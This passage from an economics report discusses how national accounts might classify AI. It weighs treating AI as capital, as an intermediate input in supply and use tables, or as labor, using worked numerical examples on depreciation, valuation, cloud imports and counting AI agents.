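| AI capital income | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| Wages | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 140 |
| AI income per 100 of wages | 10 | 40 | 125 | 50 | 43 |

The accounts make insurance look as if it uses hardly any AI, and make the providers look extremely capital-intensive. The correction moves 30 from the providers to insurance and leaves the total at 60. If the providers are domestic, AI can therefore spread through insurance without changing capital's share of national income, so economists can't rely on that share alone to detect the spread.

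This reasoning assumes that the fee equals the cost of the capital. If a provider has enough market power to charge 30 for services that cost 20, the extra 10 is an economic rent, meaning income above what the provider needs to stay in business. Total income is still correct, but the recorded capital share overstates what AI capital contributes because it includes the rent. The shadow stock in the example is then 50 instead of about 33. If a provider charges less than cost to win customers, both figures are too low.

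Fees for AI services also pay for electricity and staff, which are not capital. Korinek and McKelvey roughly estimate that these account for about a tenth of US revenue from AI services, though the staffing figure is one of their provisional assumptions. Most of the fee goes to chips, buildings, models and profit, so treating all of it as rent on capital only slightly overstates capital's share.

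Bontadini and colleagues apply the correction to US business data for 1987 to 2024. The share of income going to software capital rises sharply from 2017, mostly within the industries that produce software. When they add payments for cloud services to the capital income of all other industries, the gap between software producers and the rest narrows appreciably. This is good evidence that the usual figures miss a lot of rented computing, but much weaker evidence about AI, because they could not separate AI from other cloud services.

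They also expect the present treatment to understate TFP growth in industries that use AI. Deducting the fees lowers value added and therefore measured TFP, while leaving out the shadow stock raises measured TFP. They think the deduction matters more when cloud use is growing fast. In the earlier growth-accounting example, however, recorded TFP growth was higher with AI as an intermediate input than with AI as capital. The fee and the capital services are the same amount by definition, so TFP growth would be understated only if there were some further error, such as a price index that overstates growth in the deducted services.

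### Reorganization and the productivity J-curve

Firms seldom gain much from a new technology if they change nothing else. Bontadini and colleagues cite an example from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which a manufacturer that installs flexible machinery also has to rearrange jobs, supplier relationships, flows of information and incentives. The firm pays for this work in the current year, but the benefit lasts, which is the usual reason for calling spending an investment. Official accounts nevertheless record most of this spending as a current cost.

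The omission makes productivity appear to fall before it rises. Suppose a firm's ten workers produce output worth 100 a year. For two years, two of them stop serving customers and redesign the firm's work around AI. Recorded output falls to 80, and output per worker falls from 10 to 8. If statisticians counted the redesign as output worth 20 a year, the total would still be 100. In the third year all ten workers return to their ordinary jobs and produce 115, so recorded output per worker rises to 11.5. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of it dips before it climbs above its starting point.

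The firm was no less efficient during the dip, and its later gain is partly a return on the work done then. The redesign cost 40. If the user cost of such an asset is 30% a year, its services are worth 12, so 12 of the additional 15 repays the earlier effort and only about 3 is TFP growth. More generally, the error in measured TFP growth is roughly:

(income share of the unrecorded capital × its growth) − (output share of the unrecorded investment × its growth)

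Early on, investment grows from almost nothing and little capital has accumulated, so measured TFP growth is too low. Later, investment levels off while the accumulated capital raises output, so measured TFP growth is too high.

The sums involved could be large. In *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI investment in the European Union was €257 billion in 2023, 41% of it in skills. The skills category includes technology specialists' pay as well as corporate training, so much of it is probably ordinary labor cost. The estimate also relies on indicators such as patents and academic programs to infer AI's share of broader totals.

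A dip in productivity does not show that a firm is building an asset, since a failed AI project would produce the same dip. Only a later rise in productivity distinguishes the two cases, and by then the figures are less useful for deciding policy. Ownership is also a difficulty, because a firm keeps its redesigned procedures when employees leave but loses the skills it paid for, and the SNA does not count human capital as an asset.

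The J-curve is also separate from the question of how to classify AI itself, because the firm in the example would show the same dip and recovery whether it owned its AI or paid for it by use. The J-curve is a reason to count reorganization as investment, since capitalizing models alone would leave out something firms need to benefit from them.

### How long a model lasts

A fixed asset has to be used in production for more than a year, and some AI models may not last that long. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI at a given level of performance falls by about 94% a year. A developer facing competition that lowers prices this fast may withdraw a model within months.

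Supporters of the capital view can reply that a model may stay in use long after better ones appear, as much old software does. Its successor may also reuse its training data, code and research findings, so the spending on these would remain useful after the model is retired. But a model that a developer makes, uses and discards within ten months is a current cost under the SNA's rule.

Statisticians already handle short-lived data by assuming a short average life for all data. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a consultation draft of the SNA's chapter on the subject, acknowledges that this shortcut overstates gross value added. Net figures are overstated less, because depreciation soon removes the excess.

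Korinek and McKelvey's estimates of US spending on training give a sense of how much the assumed life matters. They put the computing alone at about $18 billion in 2023, $45 billion in 2024 and $110 billion in 2025. The 2025 paper by Bontadini and colleagues uses a standard rule for building up a stock:

this year's stock = this year's investment + (1 − depreciation rate) × last year's stock

Ignoring price changes and any training before 2023, the stock of models at the end of 2025 is about $150 billion if they lose 30% of their value a year, and about $119 billion if they lose 80%. The difference is fairly small because most of the spending is recent. Depreciation in 2026 varies more, from about $45 billion at the lower rate to $95 billion at the higher one. The choice of service life would therefore change net domestic product by around $50 billion without affecting GDP.

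DZ.7 raises the opposite possibility, that AI may outlast ordinary software because it learns. Its example is Stitch Fix, a clothing company whose AI helps stylists choose what to send each customer and becomes more accurate as customers keep or return items. The Working Group suggests recording such an improvement as a larger flow of capital services if the firm owns the AI, and as a fall in price if it subscribes. It also expects AI to depreciate differently from software.

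An improving system still loses value as its remaining life gets shorter. Suppose a system provides services worth 60, 90, 100 and 50 over four years. Ignoring interest, it is worth 300 at the start, 240 after one year, 150 after two and 50 after three. It loses 20% of its value in the first year, 38% in the second and 67% in the third. A constant rate, as in the rule above, would write the system down too fast at first and too slowly later. That is a reason to choose a different depreciation schedule, but it doesn't weaken the case for treating the system as an asset. Some of the cost of improvement is also recorded. When a supplier pays to collect users' data and add it to its own data assets, the United Nations draft counts the expense as investment in data.

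Obsolescence seems the more serious concern for the large models that now dominate spending. The Working Group had in mind systems that gradually adapt to a firm's own customers, whereas a general-purpose model competes with every new release.

### What a model is worth

Cost is a poor guide to the value of any one model. If two developers each spend 100 on training, and one model attracts millions of customers while the other attracts none, statisticians who value both at cost record each as an asset worth 100. Costs also go out of date. Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. At constant computing prices, a developer could spend about 33 to match a model that cost 100 to train a year earlier.

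In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) list asset valuation, price indexes and depreciation among the acknowledged problems in measuring AI. They point out that valuing data by adding up its costs assumes that the way data is produced doesn't change, when AI is making data much cheaper to produce. Likewise, if a company uses AI to generate an advertising jingle for almost nothing and uses it for years, valuing the jingle at cost records an asset worth almost nothing. Valuing training data is circular, because the data is worth more when better models can learn from it, and the models get better partly because of the data.

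Statisticians already accept similar flaws when they value own-account software, R&D and mineral exploration at cost. Across many projects, the successes and failures may roughly average out. That defense is weaker for AI because, as Bontadini and colleagues note, a few firms make most of the investment in frontier models. One very successful model or one expensive failure could make the total badly wrong.

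A model can also be valued by the income it earns. Korinek and McKelvey assume that providers charge 1.5 times what the computing costs them, and that the margin is a return on the models and the software around them. They estimate this margin at about $55 billion in the United States in 2025, or $44 billion after subtracting the pay of the engineers who run the services. A statistician could estimate such margins over a model's expected life and discount them, as in the SNA's example of an asset that earns less each year. But the 1.5 is an assumption based on limited data about company margins, and a free chatbot has no fee from which to calculate a margin. Strassner, who heads the IMF division responsible for these statistics, listed experiments in valuing AI software as a high priority.

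These valuation problems don't justify treating training as a current cost, since that amounts to valuing every model at zero. If customers are paying to use a model, its training cost is probably closer to its true value than zero is. But the problems do make estimates of the total stock of AI capital much less reliable than estimates of what developers spent.

### Whose capital it is

The shadow capital stock conflicts with the rule of economic ownership, under which the models and chips behind a pay-per-use service are the provider's assets.

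Bontadini and colleagues reply that the accounts are right about ownership, but that economists also need to know where the capital is used in production. The United Nations draft partly agrees, acknowledging that the move from owned equipment to cloud services complicates the analysis of economic growth and TFP. It proposes publishing more detail on purchases of cloud services, which would still leave the assets recorded under the provider.

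The reply also applies to other rented capital. The accounts do not assign trucks or offices under an operating lease to the firms that use them. If economists assigned only AI capital to its users, an insurer that rents its AI would appear to use more capital than an equally large insurer that rents its cars and buildings, so a consistent correction would have to cover every operating lease.

Only one customer can drive a truck at a time, but a model can serve thousands at once, so nothing physical determines how much of it each customer uses. The shadow stock divides the model in proportion to fees, so a large bank that negotiates a 50% discount would appear to use half as much AI capital as a competitor that does the same work at full price. Bontadini and colleagues do not ask statisticians to change any balance sheets, and the estimate seems better suited to a supplementary table, where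 readers can compare it with what the providers own.

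## The case for intermediate inputs

There is a good case for continuing to record pay-per-use AI as an intermediate input, as the national accounts already do. Even economists who see AI as capital need to know how much each industry spends on it, because they estimate the shadow capital stock from what customers pay for AI services.

### Who bears the risk

Suppose a law firm pays an AI provider by the token to review contracts. The firm owns nothing that it could depreciate, sell or borrow against. If another provider releases a better model four months later, the firm can switch, and the first provider bears the loss on its old model, as well as the cost of idle chips. Recording the firm's payments as purchases of services, and so as intermediate inputs, matches the transaction and requires no assumption about how long the model will last.

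Businesses have already made this change with ordinary computing. Niebel and Schomburg (2024), in *Cloud computing ICT investments and productivity*, describe buying cloud services as turning computing from a fixed investment into an intermediate input. Dutch figures for 2018, reproduced in an OECD handbook on digital statistics, fit this description. Businesses used €6.5 billion of the €10.3 billion in paid cloud services as intermediate inputs, while €3.1 billion went to exports and €0.7 billion to households. None was investment, partly because a customer who takes on the risks of owning a server is, by definition, no longer buying a cloud service.

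The evidence on AI is more limited. In July 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported that UK industries most commonly adopt AI by using free software or buying software from outside. Bought software may include multi-year licenses, which count as assets, so the survey does not show how many businesses strictly rent.

Economists can still account for an intermediate input separately when they analyze growth. The BEA (2026) uses a framework called KLEMS, for capital (K), labor, energy, materials and services, which counts purchased services such as cloud computing as an input alongside capital and labor. With a separate figure for AI services, economists could calculate how much those services contribute to an industry's output, as they do for machines.

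### An AI row in the supply and use tables

Coyle and Poquiz want a separate figure for purchases of AI. They argue that treating AI as an intermediate input would show which industries are adopting it and help economists analyze productivity. Economists now infer AI's role from software investment, R&D and total factor productivity, none of which shows how much AI each industry buys.

The natural place for the figure is in the supply and use tables, from which statisticians build much of GDP. The supply table lists where each product comes from, whether a domestic industry or imports. The use table lists where it goes. Each row is a product, and the columns are the industries that use it up, followed by final uses such as household consumption, investment and exports. In a hypothetical economy, part of a use table with an AI row might look like this:

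| | Banks | Law firms | Builders | Households | Exports | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI services | 30 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10 | 80 |
| Other purchased inputs | 370 | 80 | 398 | | | |
| Value added | 600 | 300 | 400 | | | |
| Output | 1,000 | 400 | 800 | | | |

Banks spend the most on AI, but law firms spend a larger share of their output on it, at 5% compared with 3% for banks and 0.25% for builders. Without the AI row, this spending would be hidden in a wider category such as computer services.

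The table also lets statisticians check their estimates, because supply must equal use. If domestic providers produce 50 and imports are 30, total supply is 80. If exports and household use take 28, businesses should account for the other 52. If a survey of businesses finds only 40, statisticians have missed 12 or overestimated something else.

The digital supply and use tables that the OECD promotes provide a precedent by giving cloud computing its own row. The OECD lists intermediate consumption of cloud services among the high-priority indicators for countries to publish.

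### Deciding what belongs in the row

Existing product categories are little help. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) point out that the US tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have only one general category for engineering services. The BEA's satellite accounts, which regroup the national accounts around a theme such as the digital economy, therefore all rely on outside data to isolate the relevant products. For cloud computing, the BEA first used census categories, but these included unrelated internet and data products, so it switched to figures from a market research company.

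Statisticians would also need a rule for services that other businesses produce with AI. The OECD's handbook discusses a similar problem with streaming. Netflix buys cloud computing and sells entertainment, so only its purchase belongs in the cloud row. By the same reasoning, a law firm that drafts contracts with AI buys an AI service and sells legal advice. Otherwise the AI row would eventually include most of the services sector.

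AI agents could be hard to classify under that rule. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a consultation draft, notes that most cloud services replace capital, but that payroll, accounting and customer service delivered through the cloud replace labor. It would classify these services as computing if they mainly automate standard tasks, and as consulting if they mainly provide business advice. An agent that automates business advice fits both descriptions.

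### The missing spending figures

Coyle and Poquiz compare two UK surveys, from 2023 and 2024, that agree closely on AI adoption. About 20% of the businesses in one and 19% in the other were using AI, and even in construction the shares were 12% and 11%. But such surveys usually don't record how much businesses spend on AI or which types of AI services they use, so a builder who drafts one email a week with a chatbot counts the same as one who plans every project with AI.

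The same gap appeared with cloud computing. Ker's *Measuring cloud services use by businesses* turned to supply and use tables because adoption surveys don't show how intensively businesses use cloud services or how much they spend on them. In June 2026 the ONS added questions about how extensively businesses use AI, and 10% of adopters with ten or more employees reported extensive use. That is more informative than a yes or no, but statisticians can't calculate spending from it.

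Coyle (2025), in *Measuring AI's economic impact*, lists other basic facts that are missing or incomplete, such as which sectors use generative AI and what they use it for. Coyle and Poquiz suggest that agencies start with administrative or transaction data on the AI services that firms buy. Agencies could also ask firms directly about these purchases. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts has drafted a survey form that asks businesses roughly how much they spend each year on cloud services from abroad, and an AI version would need few changes.

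The answers might not be reliable, however. When the BEA asked multinational companies about their sales of cloud services, few responded. Some companies that sold no cloud services reported revenue they thought their own move to the cloud had helped generate. A question about AI could have the same problems, so statisticians should probably also ask the large AI providers for their sales by customer industry.

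### Are investment figures enough?

Carol Corrado (2025), one of the economists behind the shadow capital stock, reviews Coyle and Poquiz's paper in *Review of "Making AI Count"* and agrees that official statistics adapt too slowly. US industry accounts still group software publishers with newspaper and book publishers, which hampered Corrado's research on AI. But Corrado is less convinced that updating input-output information is urgent, and would give the same urgency to capital flow tables, which show which industries invest in which assets.

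Corrado argues that existing measures of software already contain AI, so economists can infer its effects from the production and use of software assets, as they did with steam, electricity and information technology. On this approach, software and software R&D account for about half of the growth in US nonfarm labor productivity from 2017 to 2024. Corrado takes this as a sign that AI has already had a very large impact. That conclusion seems too strong, because the figure covers all software, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

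Economists disagree partly because they are asking different questions. An economist estimating how much AI adds to national growth can start with the assets of the firms that build it, but one studying whether law firms or builders are using it needs data on what those industries buy. Corrado accepts that the input-output tables will need new data as AI spreads across industries in different proportions from older software.

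Measuring total AI spending also takes both the use table and the capital flow table. Suppose the law firms in the example spend another 30 a year on multi-year AI licenses. The use table shows their 20 of metered AI, and the capital flow table shows the 30. If the firms replace half of the licenses with monthly contracts at the same price, the AI row in the use table rises from 20 to 35, although they use no more AI than before. The capital flow table falls from 30 to 15, and total spending is still 50. Brookings' *Counting AI* recommends accounts that identify both AI capital and AI services, and the ONS describes its planned AI account as a possible framework for tracking investment, production and use.

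### Purchases that cancel out of GDP

A use table records what businesses spend on AI as an intermediate input, so its AI row is useful for measuring adoption, though not benefits. One objection is that statisticians subtract this spending when they calculate GDP, so it counts only through what it helps to produce, but the table shows the purchases before that subtraction.

AI can also reduce recorded output while people receive the same service. Coyle and Poquiz cite faster legal work and accurate medical advice from chatbots as examples. Economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call this output-saving technical change.

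The effect on GDP depends on who buys the AI service. Suppose a manufacturer replaces legal advice costing 100 with an AI service costing 10. If neither provider buys inputs and no other prices change, the law firm's value added falls by 100, the AI provider's rises by 10 and the manufacturer's rises by 90, so GDP is unchanged. If a household makes the same switch, consumption and GDP both fall by 90 until the household spends its savings on something else. Whether real GDP also falls depends on whether statisticians treat the AI's advice as the same service at a lower price.

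### Free and bundled AI

When businesses use free AI, there is no payment to record as an intermediate input. Coyle and Poquiz cite May 2025 figures showing that about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users, just under 4%, paid for its standard plan. Many people use free tools at work. In the ONS article, businesses in manufacturing, retail and hospitality most commonly adopted AI through free software. The article also reports that 55% of employed people said they used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with ten or more employees said they used it. The difference may arise because staff use tools that their employers do not count.

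GDP can still include the cost of free AI services. The United Nations draft explains that free products from commercial firms enter GDP through the prices of the products they help to sell. But the cost is assigned to the wrong industries. If banks pay a provider 100, of which 30 covers the cost of free accounts that shops use, the AI row shows 100 for banks and nothing for shops. Statisticians could move the 30 to shops, perhaps using the price of a paid plan as a guide, but they would have no transaction to check the adjustment against. For industries that rely on free tools, a survey of use is probably more informative than the AI row.

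Customers pay for bundled AI, but only as part of a package. Coyle and Poquiz note that statisticians could treat an AI feature in Microsoft 365 as an improvement in quality and adjust the price index. This would help measure output but would not show how much AI each industry receives. Bundling also affects the capital classification. Corrado thinks it has already made the 2025 SNA's separate line for AI software "next to useless".

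Corrado sees an opportunity for hedonic price indexes, which estimate what buyers pay for each feature of a product. For the office package whose price rose from 30 to 35, such an index would support putting only the additional 5 in the AI row. The method works only while sellers offer packages both with and without AI.

### Assets that cost almost nothing to make

The problem of the almost costless advertising jingle also arises with much larger assets. Suppose a broadcaster spends 2 on AI services to make a children's series that it will show for years, and a human studio would have charged 500. The AI services are an intermediate input, but the series is a fixed asset. If statisticians valued the series at cost, they would record it at 2 instead of 500.

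That may be the right value in current prices. If any broadcaster could make an equally good series for 2, this one is worth little more. But if children love its characters and the broadcaster owns the rights, the series could earn hundreds. Market prices would then be a better guide, but it is unclear what unit to price, a problem Coyle and Poquiz raise for AI-generated songs. Length and complexity are poor measures, and few people would value an unknown song as much as one by Taylor Swift. Without a unit, statisticians also cannot build a price index to show that the broadcaster has as much new programming as before.

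This valuation problem would also arise if the broadcaster owned its AI, since the cost of using it for one series might be just as small. The problem is therefore not a reason to reject classifying AI as an intermediate input.

### AI from abroad

Many countries buy most of their AI from foreign providers, whose servers may be in a third country. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts works through a case in which customers in country A pay 100 to a cloud company's headquarters in country C. A subsidiary in country B does the computing, and the headquarters sends it 60 to cover its costs.

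| | Recorded by where the computing takes place | Recorded by who receives the payment |
|---|---|---|
| A's imports | 100 from B | 100 from C |
| B's exports | 100 | 60 |
| C's exports minus imports | 0 | 40 |
| Dividends from B to C | 40 | 0 |

The Working Group considers the first method ideal but the second more practical, because even providers may not know where a computation takes place. The choice of method moves 40 of GDP between B and C. The first method also seems less than ideal for AI, because the fee pays for a model as well as for computing, and the headquarters may own the model.

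A's imports are 100 under both methods, so A can fill in its own AI row without knowing where the servers are. A will find it harder to know which countries it depends on. Some cloud providers bill from Luxembourg but have their headquarters elsewhere, and Ireland and the Netherlands, with 2% of the OECD's GDP, accounted for 53% of its exports of computer services in 2016. Coyle and Poquiz recommend multiregional input-output tables, which link the tables of many countries, so that governments can see how far they rely on foreign AI. These tables are limited by the quality of the trade data. In a September 2025 survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, countries reported difficulty separating short-term from long-term cloud contracts, a distinction that helps determine whether a customer has bought a service or an asset.

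Foreign supply also strengthens the case for the AI row. The OECD warns that firms and countries that replace their own equipment with cloud services may appear to be "de-digitalising" if analysts measure digitalisation by investment.

### More AI, or a different way of working

Coyle and Poquiz acknowledge that their proposal would miss changes in how production is organized. If input-output tables had existed in the Industrial Revolution, they write, the tables would have shown more steam engines and more cotton but not the factory system. Statisticians would have had to count new factories and urban textile workers to see that. Similarly, a drug company today might buy legal and accounting services as before, while AI changes how its suppliers and its own laboratories work.

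Input-output analysis can recover part of this. In the earlier example, AI makes up 5% of law firms' output by value, so a drug company that buys 200 of legal services indirectly uses about 10 of AI. Repeating the calculation for every supplier, and for the suppliers' suppliers, gives the total AI spending behind an industry's output. That total doesn't show how people's work has changed. For example, a newspaper might use AI to write routine articles and replace its reporters with a smaller staff of editors who check them, and the editors would have the same occupation code as the reporters. Coyle and Poquiz propose collecting data on workers' tasks and time to capture such changes.

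They also consider TFP too blunt, because it does not show how AI makes a firm more efficient. Corrado replies that TFP will still capture the resulting cost reductions, as it did for earlier technologies, and that it gives economists a baseline for asking whether one firm's use of AI benefits others.

To study reorganization, Corrado would add statistics by business function. Business functions, which Corrado calls the "occupations of enterprises", are activities a firm must carry out, such as research, marketing, transport and information technology, whether it does them itself or pays somebody else. Suppose an insurer employs 60 people in claims and 20 in information technology, then gives most of the claims work to AI agents, leaving 15 people in claims and 30 in information technology. The use table would show that insurance buys more AI, and employment statistics would show 35 fewer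 jobs. Figures by function would show more of the reorganization, because they would record that claims lost 45 people and information technology gained 10.

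## The case for labor

Some large companies already describe AI agents as staff. In January 2026 Bob Sternfels, who leads the consultancy McKinsey, said that its workforce included 25,000 AI agents alongside 40,000 people, according to SightsIn Plus' *McKinsey Workforce* (2026). IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that he expects the two numbers to become equal. Ubergizmo's *NEC Gives AI Employees Their Own Division* (2026) describes a division of AI agents at the Japanese technology company NEC that has human resources and stress checks. Kobie (2026), in *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*, reports that the chief executive of ServiceNow, a software company, predicts 2.5 agents for every human in the near future. The headcount in that title evidently covers only people, since including the agents would have raised it.

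Dunham (2026) writes in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that more companies are putting agents on their organization charts. Clark (2026) points out in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?* that managers' salaries have long depended on the size of their workforce, so a manager may have a reason to count agents generously.

People who describe AI as labor may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that AI agents are workers, in law and in the national accounts. Another is that AI is a separate factor of production, a basic input alongside capital and labor. The weakest is that economists should add AI's work to human work when they analyze output, but leave the accounts unchanged.

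### Workers in law and in the accounts

AI agents resemble workers in the work they do. Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that agents able to plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods, with little direct human oversight, may spread across the economy in the coming decade. Many office jobs involve the same kind of work.

The accounts classify labor by who supplies it. The United Nations' *Chapter 19* (2008), a draft for the 2008 SNA, begins by stating that "Economic activity is essentially human activity", and the 2025 SNA still reserves labor for persons. Countries raised no substantive issues when the United Nations asked them in 2024 whether the new labor chapter contained errors or inconsistencies.

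Being unpaid does not by itself disqualify AI agents as labor. Under the United Nations' new labor chapter, *Chapter 16* (2024), an unpaid volunteer at a charity counts toward its labor input, and statisticians enter nothing as remuneration. But an agent lacks the standing of a person who can agree to work for an employer. Legal personality alone might not be enough to qualify it, since a law firm is a legal person and can sign contracts, yet a client that hires one buys a service and gains no employee.

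Recording AI's earnings as pay would also raise the problem of who receives it. In the accounts, employers' pay goes to households. An AI agent has no household, so statisticians would have to show its owner, usually a corporation, receiving wages.

Even if statisticians accepted all this, they would leave most AI out of its users' labor input, because they would count rented agents with the provider, as they count temporary workers with the employment agency. The six AI workers that the firm had in the labor version of the earlier example would belong to the provider, and the firm's accounts would look just as they do when AI is an intermediate input. A bank would have AI staff if it ran its own model, but not if it rented the same model.

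### Horses, robots and enslaved people

Doing work has never been enough to make something labor in the national accounts. A horse that pulls a plow is a fixed asset, and so is a robot that welds car bodies, even if it replaced a human welder. Supporters of counting AI agents as labor could reply that a horse needs a driver, while an agent can decide how to divide up a task. That difference is real, but the accounts do not classify assets by how much supervision they need.

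In the American South before the Civil War, the law treated enslaved people as property. Owners listed them in inventories with prices, and estimates of the region's wealth include those sums as capital. Emancipation removed this capital from the totals, although many of the same people went on doing the same work. Economic historians who study what plantations produced count enslaved people's work as labor, which it always was. The people themselves were counted as capital only because the law let others own them.

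National accounts can classify an input by its legal ownership rather than by the nature of its work. Companies' ownership of AI therefore does not prove that its work differs in kind from a person's, which weakens one argument for counting AI as capital. This does not support the idea that AI systems are persons, but it does show that an analyst studying production may have good reason to group inputs differently from an accountant recording property.

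### Digital labor as a third factor

In *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), who work at Microsoft, a seller of AI services, propose treating "digital labor" as a factor of production alongside capital and human labor. They define digital labor as the ability of AI systems to perform cognitive tasks autonomously, such as answering customers' questions or managing a supply chain. They cite five properties of digital labor to argue that it fits neither existing factor.

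Proponents of counting AI as labor start with the fact that AI is intangible. A model consists of code and numbers, and company accounting rules keep most AI that a firm develops for itself off the balance sheet. But software is also intangible, and the national accounts treat it as capital, as do the proponents in their own comparison of the three factors.

Scalability is a more distinctive property. A human agent can help only a few customers a day, whereas an AI customer service agent can handle 1,000 queries as easily as one. Economists would call the AI model non-rival, because one customer's use leaves no less for others, though the owner can still exclude people who do not pay. Copying the model costs almost nothing, but each query takes up computing capacity that no other query can use at that moment. If providers charge 1.5 times their computing costs, as Korinek and McKelvey assumed,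 two-thirds of the fee pays for computing. An AI service therefore combines a non-rival model with rival computing hardware, and both already count as capital.

Farach and colleagues consider self-improvement perhaps the most novel property of AI. They quote the economist Robert Hall's remark that "a lathe never sharpens itself", and contrast the lathe with a coding assistant that learns from the code it helps to write. If AI becomes more productive the more a firm uses it, returns could increase where economists usually expect them to diminish. But they say the improvement depends on the right data and on human guidance. The national accounts already treat some spending on such data as investment.

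AI also loses value quickly and unpredictably. Its data goes out of date, its performance can deteriorate if it trains on text that other models wrote, and a better algorithm can suddenly make it obsolete. Farach and colleagues conclude that treating AI as just another type of capital misunderstands it. But this loss of value seems to call for a different depreciation schedule more than for a new factor of production.

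The best argument for treating AI separately is that it may replace labor more easily than buildings and trucks do. If it does, economists who add them all together as capital will misjudge what happens to wages when the total grows. AI can replace people entirely in structured tasks and assist them in tasks that need judgment, and one worker may direct several agents. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) extends this reasoning by including "AGI labor" and "AGI capital" as separate inputs in its equation for output. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any cognitive work people can do. In this model, wages fall if AGI labor is a close substitute for human labor, but the gains can spread widely if the two complement each other. The argument supports separating AI from other inputs, but economists could do that just as well by dividing capital into AI and everything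 else.

Farach and colleagues also point to a precedent. In the mid-20th century, Gary Becker and Theodore Schultz argued that economists should treat education and skills as a form of capital. Other economists resisted at first, but by 1992 a standard growth model included human capital as a separate input and explained differences between countries better as a result. The precedent supports adding a new variable to economists' models more than adding a new class to the accounts, because the SNA still does not record human capital as an asset. Productivity statisticians account for skill by weighting hours by pay, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a porter's.

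Farach and colleagues begin with the problem that AI's contribution gets lost in TFP. Adding a third factor would not by itself solve this, because the loss occurs when statisticians fail to measure an input, however they classify it. Bontadini and colleagues see less need for new theory, since the effects economists expect from AI, such as automating tasks and reorganizing production, fit existing models.

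Farach and colleagues concede that digital labor receives no wages and that its "compensation" is the return to its owner. Adding a third factor would therefore not add a third group of people who receive income. If a national income of 100 includes 20 from AI, 25 from other capital and 55 from human labor, the owners of AI and other capital receive 45 whether or not AI is counted as a separate factor.

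### Adding AI to labor in economic models

Some models of an economy with AGI do put AI in the place that labor usually occupies. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, compares the inputs that mattered in three eras:

- Before industry: output = *A* × *F*(land, labor)
- Industrial age: output = *A* × *F*(capital, labor)
- Age of AGI: output = *A* × *F*(capital, labor + machines)

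Here *A* is the level of technology, *F* is a rule for combining the inputs, and machines are AI computing power and robots. The plus sign means a machine can replace a worker completely. Korinek points out that people can produce more machines, just as they can produce more capital, and expects the distinction between the two to blur.

To add computing power to hours of work, economists need a conversion rate. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, supplies one for each type of work. Restrepo has sat on an advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025. In words, the formula is:

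effective labor = human labor + (computing power ÷ computing power needed to do one unit of human work)

Suppose AI takes two hours on a chip to review as many contracts as a lawyer reviews in one hour. A firm with 1,000 hours of lawyers' time and 600 chip-hours then has 1,300 hours of effective labor. If better algorithms cut the AI's time to half an hour, the same 600 chip-hours equal 1,200 hours of lawyers' time, and the total rises to 2,200 without the firm buying anything new.

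Restrepo also converts in the other direction, expressing human skills in "compute-equivalent units", the computing power needed to reproduce the most demanding work that people with a given skill do. The cost of that computing power determines what employers will pay. If an hour of a lawyer's work takes two chip-hours at $3 each, hiring the lawyer for an hour saves $6 of computing, and competition pushes the hourly wage toward $6. Income not paid as wages goes to the owners of the computing power. Restrepo therefore adds AI to labor when calculating output but leaves it out of the labor share, which falls toward zero as computing power grows.

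The name given to the machine term makes no difference to the results. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use almost the same sum for each task that machines can do, but they call the machine term capital:

output of a task = (capital × its efficiency) + (labor × its efficiency)

These models show that AI can replace human labor in production, which an economist can accept without reclassifying anything in the accounts.

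Adding AI hours to human hours can also mislead when people still have to do part of the job. Suppose a building permit takes an hour of design review and an hour of site inspection. A city with 200 hours of staff time a week issues 100 permits. It then buys AI that can supply 900 hours of design review a week but cannot visit a site. Staff move to inspections, and the city issues 200 permits. Total labor input, including AI, has risen 5.5-fold, from 200 hours to 1,100, while output has only doubled. The city cannot use the other 700 hours of AI review until it finds more inspectors.

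Korinek and Suh avoid this error by applying the sum only to tasks below a threshold of complexity, above which only people can work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that output depends on cognitive and physical work in fixed income shares, and that only people can do at least one essential physical task. If physical work earns 30% of income, people then continue to receive 30% however much computing power the economy adds. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is checking AI's work, which would limit how much AI labor a firm can use even in purely cognitive jobs. Restrepo expects that enough computing power will eventually overcome such limits. For measuring labor input in the next few years, however, doing the sum separately for each kind of work would be safer.

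### What counts as one AI worker

A statistician who wants to add AI to the labor force first has to decide what to count. Counting people works fairly well because each person has one body and limited hours in the day. An AI model has neither limit, and a firm can start or stop copies of it within seconds.

Suppose an insurer sets up 12 agents, each with a named role such as checking for fraud. Together they process 6,000 claims a day. At the busiest moment, the insurer has 400 copies open. Each claim takes 15 minutes from start to finish, but the AI is active for only three of them and spends the rest waiting for documents or replies. It processes 50,000 tokens per claim, and the insurer pays $0.40. An experienced employee would need 20 minutes per claim and costs $30 an hour. With an eight-hour working day, the insurer could report any of these numbers:

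| Unit | Daily amount | "AI workers" |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, divided by an employee's daily cost | $2,400 | 10 |
| Agents set up | 12 | 12 |
| Hours active | 300 | 38 |
| Hours open | 1,500 | 188 |
| Human-equivalents | 2,000 hours | 250 |
| Copies open at the peak | 400 | 400 |
| Tokens, at a typist's speed | 300 million | 11,700 |

The last line is based on a typist who writes 40 words a minute, at three-quarters of a word per token. This is a silly way to count workers, but it shows that a token total is a poor measure of work done.

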